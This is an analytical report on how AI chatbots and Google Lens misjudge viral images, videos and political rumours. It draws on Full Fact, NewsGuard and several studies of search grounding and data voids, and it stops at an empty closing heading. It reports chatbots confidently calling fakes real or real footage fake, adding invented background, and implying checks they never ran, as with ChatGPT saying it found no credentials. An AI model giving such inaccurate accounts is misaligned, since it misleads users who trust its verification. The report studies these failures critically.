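People can also use a chatbot's description as evidence of something it doesn't address. On the day of the May march, a post on X shared a picture of a crowd and said Grok had estimated it showed 200,000 to 400,000 people. Malashenko (2026) found in *Image Of Crowds Does NOT Show 'Unite The Kingdom' Rally In London* that the picture had been online since at least February and that detection tools rated it as AI-generated or edited. Even an accurate count of the people in it would therefore not have measured the size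 of the march.

### Fiction taken as news, and a real fire called fake

ChatGPT was the only model listed for mistaking fiction for news. In June 2026 people shared a clip of a warplane being shot down and claimed it showed Iranian jets trying to enter Israeli airspace. ChatGPT called it real footage of Israel's missile defence systems. Full Fact's *Clip of fighter jet being shot down is from video game* traced it to a clearer copy posted on YouTube a week before the claim. The YouTube account regularly shares scenes from the game War Thunder, and the clip ends with the game's distinctive "kill sound". The game's maker confirmed that the clip came from the game.

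In its other error of this kind, ChatGPT described a scene from an Egyptian television series as real footage of an Israeli soldier. In the scene, the blast from an artillery piece knocks down a female soldier. A tool that looks for AI-generated images might not help with either clip, because game designers and television crews can produce convincing scenes without generative AI.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the reverse mistake by dismissing a real video as AI-generated. The video showed a market fire in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, in August 2020. Posts on 8 June 2026 presented the fire as the result of an Iranian attack on energy infrastructure in Tel Aviv. Gemini correctly identified a problem with this claim but was wrong about the footage.

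Full Fact's *Video shows 2020 market fire in UAE* matched the road in the video to Google Street View and found the video in a Facebook post from August 2020. Full Fact had already traced the same clip when people shared it as a fire at Dubai airport, and BOOM had published a similar check that cited BBC reporting from 2020. The correct explanation was online before the first round, so there was no data void. Either the search missed the explanation or the model didn't connect it with the video.

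Someone who only wanted to know whether Iran had hit Tel Aviv would have reached the right conclusion. But routinely dismissing surprising footage as AI-generated would be harmful if the footage were new. Grok's rejection of the genuine Glasgow photo shows how this can happen during a live event.

### What a chatbot can do with a link or an uploaded file

If someone sends a chatbot a link to the post about the Glasgow fire, the link may not open, because social networks often block automated visitors or ask them to log in. Even if it opens, the software may pass on the caption without the video. Uploading the file avoids these problems, but it can leave out the caption, the account name and any replies correcting the post.

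The caption gives the model a place to start, but it is also the claim that needs checking. A model that reads "Tel Aviv" and searches for fires there will probably find reports of some, especially during a war, but those reports would not show that this video was filmed there. A better search would start from details in the video and treat the location as unknown.

A model given the video itself can describe what is visible, such as flames, firefighters, the style of the buildings and any readable signs. Many systems give the model only a selection of still frames, so it may never receive the one that shows a street name. Models can also misread what they receive. In June 2025 people asked Grok about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport in which the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found answers that gave the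 text as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport". Grok also switched between confirming and denying the damage, sometimes within a minute.

An accurate description of a scene doesn't establish where or when it was filmed. Burning buildings look alike in many cities. To locate one, a checker needs a feature specific to that street and an independent picture of the same spot. Full Fact used Street View this way for the Ajman fire. A famous landmark can identify the place, but it is little help with the date because it looks much the same from month to month. The best evidence for the date is often an earlier copy, since a video that was online in 2020 can't show an attack in 2026.

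The next step is to search for that earlier copy. A chatbot that searches for a written description of the picture will find reports of similar events. A reverse image search is much more useful because it compares the picture itself with others online. But it will also find the posts that spread the false caption, and these may outnumber the original.

Google Lens had this problem in 2025, when Full Fact used it to search for stills from misleading videos the charity had already checked. The Independent's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information*, which republished the charity's findings, reports that the AI Overviews for at least ten clips failed to identify fakes or made false claims. Four repeated the claims from social media. One said a crowded beach, apparently in Goa, was in Dover. Another described a plane taking off from Heathrow in May 2024 as the Air India aircraft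 that crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025.

Google reproduced some of the errors and traced them to the search results. Lens had found pages that paired a matching picture with false information, and the AI Overview drew on them. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that the AI Overview can be wrong even when Lens matches the picture correctly. Full Fact chose clips that it knew were misleading and got different answers when it repeated a search, so these results don't give an error rate. They also describe Lens as it was in mid-2025, not the current version.

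A cited link can add to the confusion. After the Huntingdon train attack in November 2025, a Lens summary attributed a fake image to a BBC report. The Independent's *Fake ‘train attack’ imagery and child obesity stats* notes that the summary linked to a real BBC article about the attack, but the article didn't contain the image. A reader who opened the link would have found confirmation of the attack, and would have had to look for the image to notice the error.

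Finally, the software can look for a provenance signal, of which there are two main kinds. Content Credentials, based on an industry standard called C2PA, are a signed record attached to the file that can show which tool made it and how it was edited. SynthID is a watermark in the image itself that a detector can find but people can't see. OpenAI uses both because resizing a file or taking a screenshot can destroy the record, while the watermark is more likely to survive.

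A model can't be relied on to notice these signals just by examining the picture, so the software has to run a separate check and give the model the result. Google explains in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that users can upload an image and ask whether AI made it. The app then checks for SynthID and combines the result with the model's reasoning. This partly supports Google's complaint that Full Fact tested its models through a developer channel. Someone who uploaded the human chain picture to the app might have got the right answer, even though Gemini 2.5 Flash failed when Full Fact sent it a question through the API.

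### NewsGuard's test with uploaded videos

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how well chatbots recognise AI-generated videos when they do get the file. For *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), its analysts made 20 videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, each promoting a false claim from NewsGuard's database. Sora puts a moving logo on its videos, so the analysts used a free tool to make a second set without it.

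They uploaded both sets to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video. Each chatbot gave 40 answers per set. An answer passed only if it identified the video as AI-generated.

| Chatbot | Failed without the logo | Failed with the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% (38 of 40) | 30% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% (37 of 40) | 7.5% |
| Gemini | 78% (31 of 40) | 0% |

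All three chatbots wrongly said that a video of a Delta Air Lines employee removing a passenger for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat was real. ChatGPT and Gemini also claimed that news sources supported a fake video of an immigration officer arresting a six-year-old.

The chatbots did much better when the logo was present, which suggests that they were mostly relying on it, though they often pointed to distortions and odd lighting as well. The logo also seemed to make them search more thoroughly for fact checks. But Grok misread it once and attributed a video about fighter jets to "Sora News", an outlet that doesn't exist.

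NewsGuard's test is the best evidence against the idea that Full Fact got its results because it used links. NewsGuard uploaded the files, and the chatbots still missed most of the fakes once the logo was gone. But it used videos made for the test, whereas a viral post may come with replies or news coverage that help a chatbot reach the right answer. Its test therefore comes closer to measuring visual detection than Full Fact's trial, which reflects the messier job of checking a post.

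The failure rates also depend on NewsGuard's scoring, which counted a refusal to answer as a failure, although "I can't tell" is a much better reply than "this is real". The chatbots rarely admitted that they couldn't detect AI content (ChatGPT in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%), so the scoring rule probably doesn't explain most of the failures. A bigger weakness is that every video was fake, so the test didn't measure how often these three chatbots would have rejected a real video, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the Ajman fire.

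An OpenAI spokesperson conceded to NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether AI made a picture or video. The company didn't explain why ChatGPT doesn't normally tell users this. Google said that Gemini's checking tool covered only content made with Google AI. In five tests, Gemini identified pictures from Google's image generator after the analysts had removed the visible watermark.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* also describes a small experiment with Content Credentials. The reporter found that Sora's download button kept the attached record, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it. When asked about a video that did contain the record, ChatGPT wrongly replied that it couldn't find one. This is only one example, but "I found no credentials" sounds like the result of a check, and users can't easily tell whether ChatGPT ran one.

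### What detectors could do by late 2026

Watermark checks became much easier to use during 2026. OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to its images in May, and Full Fact was using them by June. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* relied partly on a watermark showing that the picture came from OpenAI's tools. Like others, this fake was based on a real event, as players had held school bags in March in memory of the people killed in Minab.

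OpenAI's public tool checks images and audio files only for signals from OpenAI's own products. Google's checker covers more companies. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced on 7 October that Google was launching it as a standalone site. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that anyone can now use it to check pictures, video and audio for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow.

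If a detector finds no watermark, the image may still be AI-generated. The tool that made it may not add watermarks, or someone may have damaged the signal. OpenAI designed its checker to avoid a firm conclusion in such cases. Chatbots should do the same, since a user who is told "no watermark found" may well assume the image is real.

Positive results should also be treated with caution. Simons writes that a SynthID watermark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file. Two weeks after Google opened its detector, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Full Fact describes the images as apparently real, which is good reason to doubt the labels but doesn't prove that all five were wrong.

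Even when the detector works properly, it shows only that AI was involved, so a person still has to work out what the AI changed. Full Fact's *Image of masked men carrying axes is not a real photo*, about a picture supposedly taken at a Birmingham hospital, includes Google's explanation that a SynthID watermark means its AI generated or modified the image. A genuine photo sharpened with Google's AI could therefore carry the same mark as a completely invented one.

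Watermark checks could have resolved at most 14 of the 27 visual entries in the trial, because the other 13 involved real footage or fiction. These checks would have worked for the entries on the Ryanair window, the ambulances and the human chain, where Full Fact found a SynthID watermark.

Full Fact now combines these checks with older methods. In late November 2026, a picture spread that appeared to show severe damage to the PIF tower in Riyadh after a Houthi attack. OpenAI's detector found that the image was made with the company's tools. Full Fact's *AI picture of Saudi tower attack circulates online* (2026) also compared it with photos released by the Saudi authorities, which showed the actual damage.

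## Errors about politicians, councils and the royal family

The other six entries in Full Fact's first-round list concern what a person or organisation said or did, rather than what a picture showed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok each made three of these mistakes. Most of the stories also spread as videos or images, but a model could have answered the questions correctly without examining them.

### Prince William, the King and the Mayor of London

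In January and February 2026, videos on TikTok and Facebook claimed that Prince William had criticised London's priorities at a community event in the east of the city. A presenter, speaking in the style of a television news report, said the prince had complained that veterans and working-class families were being pushed out. Full Fact's *Prince William has not challenged Sadiq Khan over London’s priorities* (2026) found no such event in the Court Circular, the official record of royal engagements, and no credible report of the remarks. The charity also strongly suspected that the audio was AI-generated, because it had unnatural pauses and an odd rhythm.

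When Full Fact asked whether the prince had challenged the mayor, Sir Sadiq Khan, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concerns about Khan's policies. Gemini gave links as evidence, but Full Fact says they led to the sort of fake news articles it often debunks.

Full Fact doesn't name the articles, but it had already checked similar stories. *No, King Charles has not used ancient royal power* deals with four connected videos claiming that the King had frozen Mayor Sadiq Khan's powers by invoking a "sovereign safeguard authority". No such authority exists, and the King has no legal means of suspending an elected mayor. He doesn't intervene in day-to-day politics, and the only recent contact with Khan that the article mentions is when he knighted him.

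Fake stories like this are common. Reddin (2025) reported in *King Charles falsely shown discussing ‘political instability’ in AI fake videos* that Full Fact had found, in about three months, at least 45 false claims in videos featuring the King or Keir Starmer, then prime minister. Just four Facebook pages and four TikTok accounts had attracted more than 8.4 million views. Full Fact suspected that the makers wanted money from schemes that reward engagement. News organisations have little reason to report that the King has not interfered in London, so a search for his name alongside Khan's may return mostly false stories. This is one way a data void can arise.

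### Why the right verdict can hide a false statement

Chatbots usually add background to a yes or no answer, and that background can be wrong even when the answer is right. Gemini's search probably found nothing credible about Prince William's supposed remarks but returned pages about the King and the mayor. Gemini then seems to have used those pages as background without checking them. Its correct denial may even have made the added background more convincing, because the answer appeared to separate fact from rumour carefully.

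A tester who checked only whether Gemini had answered the question would have marked it correct. To catch the mistake, the tester has to check every statement in the answer, including those nobody asked about, which takes far longer than checking the verdict. Full Fact's staff looked beyond the verdict here, but the charity doesn't say how closely they checked the incidental details in every answer, so its list may leave out other errors of this kind.

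Grok made a similar mistake about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Fake news videos imitating the voice of Beth Rigby, Sky News's political editor, claimed that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass" and that Starmer had banned him from the country in response. Full Fact found no evidence of the quote or the ban. Grok correctly said that Starmer hadn't banned Mamdani, but it presented the invented quote as real. After Full Fact published its article, Grok dropped the quote but made a new mistake about Mamdani.

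Grok rejected the end of the story but accepted the beginning. A reader of its answer would have believed that Mamdani had insulted the UK, and might have repeated the quote more confidently because Grok appeared to have checked the story. Researchers test a related weakness by putting false premises into questions, but here the question was neutral and Grok introduced the false detail itself.

### How a search becomes an answer

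The links in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer about the royal family suggest that it had access to Google Search. According to Google's developer guide, a Gemini model with this access first determines whether a search could improve its answer. If so, it writes one or more search queries, processes the results and composes a reply. The reply is returned with citations that link specific passages to web pages.

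Mistakes can occur at any of these steps. A search for a clash between Prince William and Sadiq Khan will tend to return pages that mention one, and if the clash never happened, many of those pages will repeat the fake story. The model may use an unreliable page or misinterpret what a page says. It may also write something that appears in none of the pages, because it still produces text by predicting what comes next.

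An answer with a citation can still have any of these faults. The reader has to open the cited page to see whether it supports the chatbot's claim, and then decide whether the page is trustworthy. In the royal case, opening the links might not have helped much, because the fake articles may well have contained what Gemini said.

Full Fact describes the links for only this answer out of the six. It doesn't publish the searches or the full replies, so the causes of the other five errors are partly guesswork.

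### Fake reports about Katie Hopkins and York council

On 13 February 2026 a post claimed that the right-wing commentator Katie Hopkins had "unleashed hell in the Commons today" by accusing Muslim MPs of political interference. Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the story, including the phrase "unleashed hell", which suggests that it got the story from the post or from a page that copied it.

Katie Hopkins isn't an MP, and the House of Commons wasn't sitting on the day she supposedly spoke there. Full Fact's *Katie Hopkins didn’t confront Muslim MPs in the House of Commons* also found no trace of the speech in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The pictures posted of her at the despatch box carried a Google AI watermark, but the parliamentary calendar alone was enough to reject the claim.

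Full Fact's list of errors includes Gemini's statement that Hopkins "was reported" to have confronted the MPs. This cautious-sounding phrase makes a viral post sound like journalism. If Gemini had found only social media posts, its answer should have attributed the claim to them.

The City of York Council case is harder because the fake resembled something real. A supposed council statement said that many residents experienced recent flag displays as "racist, exclusionary, and rooted in imperialist history". In Full Fact's trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash responded that the council had published such statements. The council said it had never published the wording, and Full Fact's *No evidence that viral image supposedly showing York council statement on flags* (2026) found nothing similar on the council's website or social media. One of the first people to post the image agreed with a local MP that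 it was fake, but called it "a legitimate talking point".

However, the council had announced in September 2025 that it would remove flags put up without permission. Its leader, Claire Douglas, had said that flying the flag stirred memories of "racism and persecution" for some people. A search for the fake statement could easily have found reports of her remark, which would have seemed to confirm the statement. Real news reports similarly made the Ryanair picture more believable.

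Douglas's remark makes the fake more plausible, but it isn't evidence that the council issued the statement. The fake used much harsher language and attributed it to the council's equality team. To answer correctly, Gemini needed to distinguish Douglas's remark from the council's actions and the claim in the image. It could also have said that it couldn't find the statement on any official page. Full Fact also contacted the council, which a chatbot answering a question can't normally do.

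### A real lease for a different office

Grok's mistake about Number 10 North started with a genuine document. Number 10 North is a Downing Street unit set up under Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister. It is based in Heron House in Manchester city centre. On 10 June 2026 Manchester City Council approved a lease for an empty second-floor office suite there, without naming the tenant. Burnham won his seat in Parliament on 18 June and announced his plans for the unit on 29 June.

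People on social media put these facts together and claimed that the lease showed the office had been arranged before Burnham was an MP. Roch Valley Radio's *Number 10 North fact check* reports that hundreds of thousands of people viewed the claims. Grok agreed that the notice was evidence of early preparations.

The building and the dates were right, but nothing in the notice connected the suite with Number 10 North. The council told Full Fact that the suite was in a different part of Heron House and that its tenant was an unrelated public body. Number 10 North had moved into offices that the government was already leasing. The Cabinet Office also said the notice was unrelated and that preparatory work took place during the Labour leadership contest, after Burnham had become an MP.

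This explanation relies on statements from the council and the government, since the tenant's name still isn't public. Full Fact also says it can't be certain when Burnham's team first discussed the idea. Somebody may have made plans before 18 June, but Grok was wrong to treat this lease as proof that they had.

Open Council Network's *Heron House Lease (2026/05/11A)* (2026) contains an AI-generated summary of the same decision. The summary correctly describes a lease to a new tenant for a second-floor suite and doesn't mention the prime minister. Summarising the notice is much easier than judging what it proves about a political controversy. To judge that, Grok needed to notice that the key fact, the tenant's identity, was missing.

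### What Reform UK had said about prescriptions

Prescriptions are free in Wales but not in England. During a BBC programme on 15 April 2026, the Welsh first minister, Eluned Morgan, claimed that Reform UK had not said it would keep them free. Grok wrongly supported her claim.

Full Fact's *Welsh Labour makes inaccurate claim about Reform UK’s prescriptions stance* (2026) found that James Evans, a Reform candidate, had promised to keep prescriptions free in another BBC debate on 17 March. Reform UK Wales shared a clip of his promise on Facebook and X the same day. Full Fact doesn't say whether the version of Grok it tested could search posts on X. The party's Welsh manifesto didn't mention prescriptions, so checking only the manifesto would have seemed to prove Morgan right.

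Saying that a party has never promised something is risky, because a single remark can disprove it. The risk depends on how much coverage the remark would have attracted. If Prince William had attacked the Mayor of London in public, dozens of news organisations would have reported it, so finding no reports is strong evidence that it didn't happen. But a candidate's remark in a long television debate might go unreported. Grok could safely have said that the manifesto contained no such promise, but not that the party had never made one.

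### Which step goes wrong most often

Six errors are too few to show which fault is most common. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,497 wrong answers by cause. The answers came from six chatbots, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, responding to 2,100 questions based on BBC News articles from the same day.

In 38.8% of these cases, the chatbot failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it found a related source that gave different details, as Grok would have done if it relied on Reform's manifesto. The chatbot misread the right source in only 3.3% of cases. In 4.5%, it attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place, which is close to what happened with the Manchester lease. Three other AI models classified the errors and all agreed on only 54.5% of them, so the exact shares are uncertain. But a few doubtful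 cases could not explain the large gap between failed searches and misreadings.

Better search would therefore prevent many mistakes, but the questions in that study came from genuine BBC reports. Full Fact's came from rumours, where a search can find relevant pages and still do harm because the pages are fake.

Suzgun and colleagues also found that giving more citations didn't make a chatbot more reliable. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers but came fifth out of six for accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited pages least often and came third.

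### How often sources support the answers

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) examined the quality of chatbots' sources and whether those sources supported the answers. The researchers chose 100 claims that fact checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local issues. They put every claim to four chatbots in six wordings, using the public websites with search switched on.

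They then looked up credibility ratings for the cited sites and split each answer into separate factual statements. Another AI model checked whether the cited pages supported each statement, a property known as groundedness.

| Chatbot | Cited sources rated credible | Cited sources rated low-credibility | Statements supported by any cited source | Statements supported by a credible source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
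| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 82.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 84.5% | 75.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 74.1% | 71.6% |

Between 14% and 26% of the statements had no support in the cited pages. Low-credibility sources were rare, but when Qwen Chat cited at least one, about 60% of the factual statements in that answer relied on such sources. Support from credible sources was weaker for local claims, ranging from 53% for Qwen Chat to 67% for Perplexity. That could matter for stories about councils, although the local claims weren't limited to Britain or English-speaking countries.

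The study didn't include Gemini or Grok, and its credibility figures leave out sites without a rating. A little-known website that invents stories about the King might well have no rating, so the true share of bad sources could be higher. But many of the claims were old enough for fact checks to be easy to find, and about 89% of the answers from the two OpenAI models cited at least one fact-checking site. The models in Full Fact's first round, by contrast, had to answer before the charity's article was available.

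Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis carried out a much larger test of Google's AI Overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 popular US searches made between 13 March and 21 April 2026, of which 7,583 produced an Overview. The researchers split the Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and used an AI model to compare each claim with the pages the Overview cited.

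They found that 11.0% of the claims, or about one in nine, lacked proper support. The cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%, and for the remaining 1.4% the pages conflicted. One Overview said that the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to a source it cited, the mission would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

The 11% figure may be too high because the researchers didn't collect text from social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts had also changed by the time the researchers saved the pages. Claims about politics were supported more often than average, at 93.7%.

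But Xu and colleagues measured whether claims matched their sources, not whether they were true. If the fake articles said the King had intervened in London, Gemini's false statement would have counted as supported. The researchers also found that better sources didn't reliably lead to better-supported claims, so choosing better pages wouldn't fix every error.

Support can also be much weaker than the one-in-nine figure suggests. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims, but they used popular searches and compared each claim with every page in the Overview. Agnoli and colleagues used longer, more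 complicated questions and checked each statement against the pages cited for it.

Agnoli and colleagues also compared the Overviews with marking guides written by doctors. An Overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well it matched its sources. Of the Overviews for which the doctors had anticipated a particular inaccurate or harmful statement, 22.2% contained it.

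## How answers changed after Full Fact published its fact checks

After publishing each fact check, Full Fact asked the chatbots the same question again to see whether they would find the article and correct their answers. Several did so days later, often citing Full Fact's work. But five errors from the first round appeared again in the second, and in a sixth case Grok replaced its old error with a new one.

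### Which errors went away and which stayed

All three models that had accepted the Ryanair picture rejected it in the second round. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped describing the Bengali campaign video as an election win celebration, and Grok corrected its answer about the Manchester lease. Grok also recognised the picture of burning ambulances as a fake, and Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew its story about Katie Hopkins in the Commons, with both answers referring to Full Fact's articles.

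| Claim | Wrong before publication | Wrong after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Artemis II image of the Earth | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Old video of a London march | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Fake human chain at a power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
| Fake cost of living protest video | Grok | Grok |
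| 2020 market fire in the UAE | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Zohran Mamdani's supposed remarks | Grok | Grok, with a new error |

Grok made the new error when it dropped the invented quote about the UK having "lost its moral compass" and instead claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. He took office at the start of 2026, so Grok may have relied on older training text, but Full Fact doesn't publish enough of the answer to tell.

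Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistake about the market fire is the hardest to blame on a lack of sources, because fact checks of the footage were online before the first round. The model was still wrong after another article appeared.

The number of wrong answers Full Fact listed fell from 60 to seven, but the drop doesn't measure how many were corrected, because Full Fact doesn't show that it asked every model about every claim again. An answer missing from the second list may have been right, too vague to count as an error, or never collected.

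Full Fact's article describes ten answers that went from wrong to right, six that stayed wrong and Grok's answer about Mamdani. These account for 17 of the original 60 wrong answers. If the other 43 were all right the second time, the chatbots corrected 88% of their wrong answers. If Full Fact asked again about only the 17, the chatbots corrected 59% of those. The article doesn't give the delay between publication and the second question for each claim, which matters because a search engine may take time to pick up a new page.

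### The split over the Artemis II picture

Four models accepted an AI-generated image of the Earth as a photo from the Artemis II moon mission. After publication, Grok used Full Fact's work to give the right answer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated their mistake. Full Fact doesn't report what ChatGPT answered the second time.

One other Gemini model also corrected itself about what Full Fact calls "the AI images of Earth". By elimination, this was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose listed mistake was about a different fake that showed the Earth from a moon crater. So at least one Google model could access Full Fact's work on these images while two others were still getting one of them wrong.

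That makes a missing page a less likely explanation for the two failures, though Full Fact may have questioned the models at different times or published separate articles about the two pictures. The older models may not have searched, or may have used search terms that returned news about the mission. They could also have found the article but not connected it to the picture in the question.

### Why the first answers often fall into a data void

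A new fake can create a data void even when its subject is widely reported. After the Ryanair accident, for example, no one could publish a page explaining that the picture was fake until someone had investigated it. Full Fact asked its first question just before publishing its own explanation, so the first round usually took place before the most useful page existed, although the market fire was an exception.

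NewsGuard (2025) found the same delay when it audited 11 leading AI models in June 2025. Reliable information about breaking news was often scarcer than false claims or came later, and 40% of the answers either contained a falsehood or failed to address the question.

Chatbots have also become more willing to answer when they have little evidence. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in 2024 most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics. In NewsGuard's test a year later, they answered every prompt. A confident reply based on the posts that started a rumour is worse for the user than no answer.

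Data voids were a problem for search engines before chatbots existed. In an interview for Siegel Family Endowment's *AI and the Search for Truth*, the researcher Kylan Rutherford discussed a comparison of Google with Perplexity, an AI search tool, on recent stories with little reliable coverage. Perplexity generally did better but still sometimes increased people's belief in false information.

### Russian propaganda and obscure questions

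Some researchers argue that propagandists cause such errors deliberately by "grooming" LLMs, flooding the web with false stories so that they enter training data or search results. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) compared this explanation with a simpler one, that chatbots use bad sources when good ones are missing. They looked for references to the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material.

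On 22 April 2025, researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Three prompts covered widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. Five came from an earlier NewsGuard report, and five asked about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as a claim that the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The researchers used the chatbots' websites from Manchester and Bern, with four separate copies of each chatbot in each city, and collected 416 answers.

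Of the answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the link to support the claim. No answer to a broad question cited a Pravda site. The researchers concluded that the citations came from gaps in reliable coverage, since successful grooming should have affected the answers to broad questions too.

The study is good evidence about the citations but weaker evidence about the false answers. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers in each city, which accounts for about 14 of the 21 false answers, yet it never cited a Pravda site. Something other than those sites may therefore have caused most of the false answers. The researchers call the study preliminary and say they can't rule out that the chatbots made things up. Thirteen prompts are also too few to treat the 5% as a general error rate.

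NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich. Wack found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This fits Gemini's false statement about the King and the Mayor of London, which it supported with links to fake news articles.

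Propagandists can also exploit an information void they didn't create. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how a false story can spread across fringe websites until AI systems that summarise those pages reinforce it. Publishing one accurate article adds a better source but leaves the bad ones in place.

### From a published article to a corrected answer

Grok still called the human chain picture real after Full Fact published an article explaining why it was fake. The article can change an answer only after a search engine has found the page and added it to its index, the stored collection of pages it searches. Until then, even a perfect search will return only news about the protest and posts sharing the picture.

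Chatbots vary in which search index they use. According to a memo by the Washington think tank FDD (2026), Gemini uses Google's index and Anthropic's Claude uses Brave's, while OpenAI has used a mix of Bing and Google but has disclosed less about its arrangements. A new article could therefore be available to one chatbot but not another. Many large news organisations also block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Grok and at least one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles, so both could clearly access them.

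The chatbot then has to search. If it doesn't, it answers from training text that is older than the picture, and the reply may contain no sources. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites a study by Sahil Kale in which four models with search available used it for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that needed it.

A chatbot that searches the web still needs to use the right search terms. The query "human chain Iran power plant" may bring up reports that the protest happened, whereas adding "fake picture" makes a fact check much easier to find. Walters and colleagues give an example of a poor query from GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model behind their main test. Enrique Lores had taken over as PayPal's chief executive in March 2026. When they asked in August whether Alex Chriss held the job, the model searched only PayPal's own site and included Chriss's name in the query. It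 got 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on the site.

Even with a good query, the article has to rank high enough in the results for the chatbot to use it. An article published that morning may compete with dozens of posts repeating the claim, and the chatbot may treat the number of posts as confirmation.

A chatbot that finds the right fact check may still answer wrongly if it can't match the article to the picture or video it was asked about. Two old clips of the Unite the Kingdom march circulated with the same false caption, and the two fake Earth images had similar subjects. A model that received only a link may have no picture to compare with the one in the article. It might then fail to use a relevant fact check, or apply the verdict to a genuine photo of the same event.

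Finally, the chatbot has to use what the article contains. Search engines usually show a short extract, or snippet, from each page, and a chatbot can answer from the snippets without opening the pages. Full Fact puts the claim and its conclusion at the top of each article, which should help, but a snippet that included only the claim could make the page appear to support it. In *Stochastic lies* (2024), Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues suggest that chatbots sometimes pick up a false claim from a reliable report and miss the part that debunks it.

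### How often chatbots read the pages they find

Walters and colleagues measured this step with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or the wording of a drug label. When Luna searched, it answered 53.6% of the questions without opening a page. It was still right on 93.5% of the plainly worded questions it answered, so relying on search snippets often works.

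But models are more likely to give an out-of-date answer when they don't open a page. The researchers gave Luna and six configurations of openly available models the same saved search results. Across all seven, 6.4% of answers were out of date when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened.

Those figures alone don't prove that opening the page prevents mistakes, because the models may have opened pages more often for easier questions. A further experiment provides more direct evidence that it does. For about 50 outdated claims about sport, the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia page into the model's input, so the model didn't have to find or open it. One model's errors fell from 14 out of 50 to none, and another's from 11 out of 47 to one out of 50. A third, much smaller model's errors fell only from 16 out of 49 to eight.

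To see why some errors remained, the researchers then measured how strongly three of the models favoured the old and new clubs at successive layers, the stages of calculation that lead to an answer. When two of these models still answered with the old club, they had favoured the new one at earlier layers and switched back near the end. The page had therefore affected the calculation without changing the final answer. The same thing may explain some of the errors that remained after Full Fact published its articles, though those involved pictures and different models.

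Unreliable pages, by contrast, can influence an answer too much. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers gave models a reliable source and an unreliable one, and told them to ignore the unreliable one when writing a summary. Material from Reddit still influenced 57% to 67% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in Full Fact's trial, according to the AI model that graded them. A chatbot can therefore have a fact check available and still be influenced by the rumour it debunks.

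### What happened when researchers supplied the fact checks

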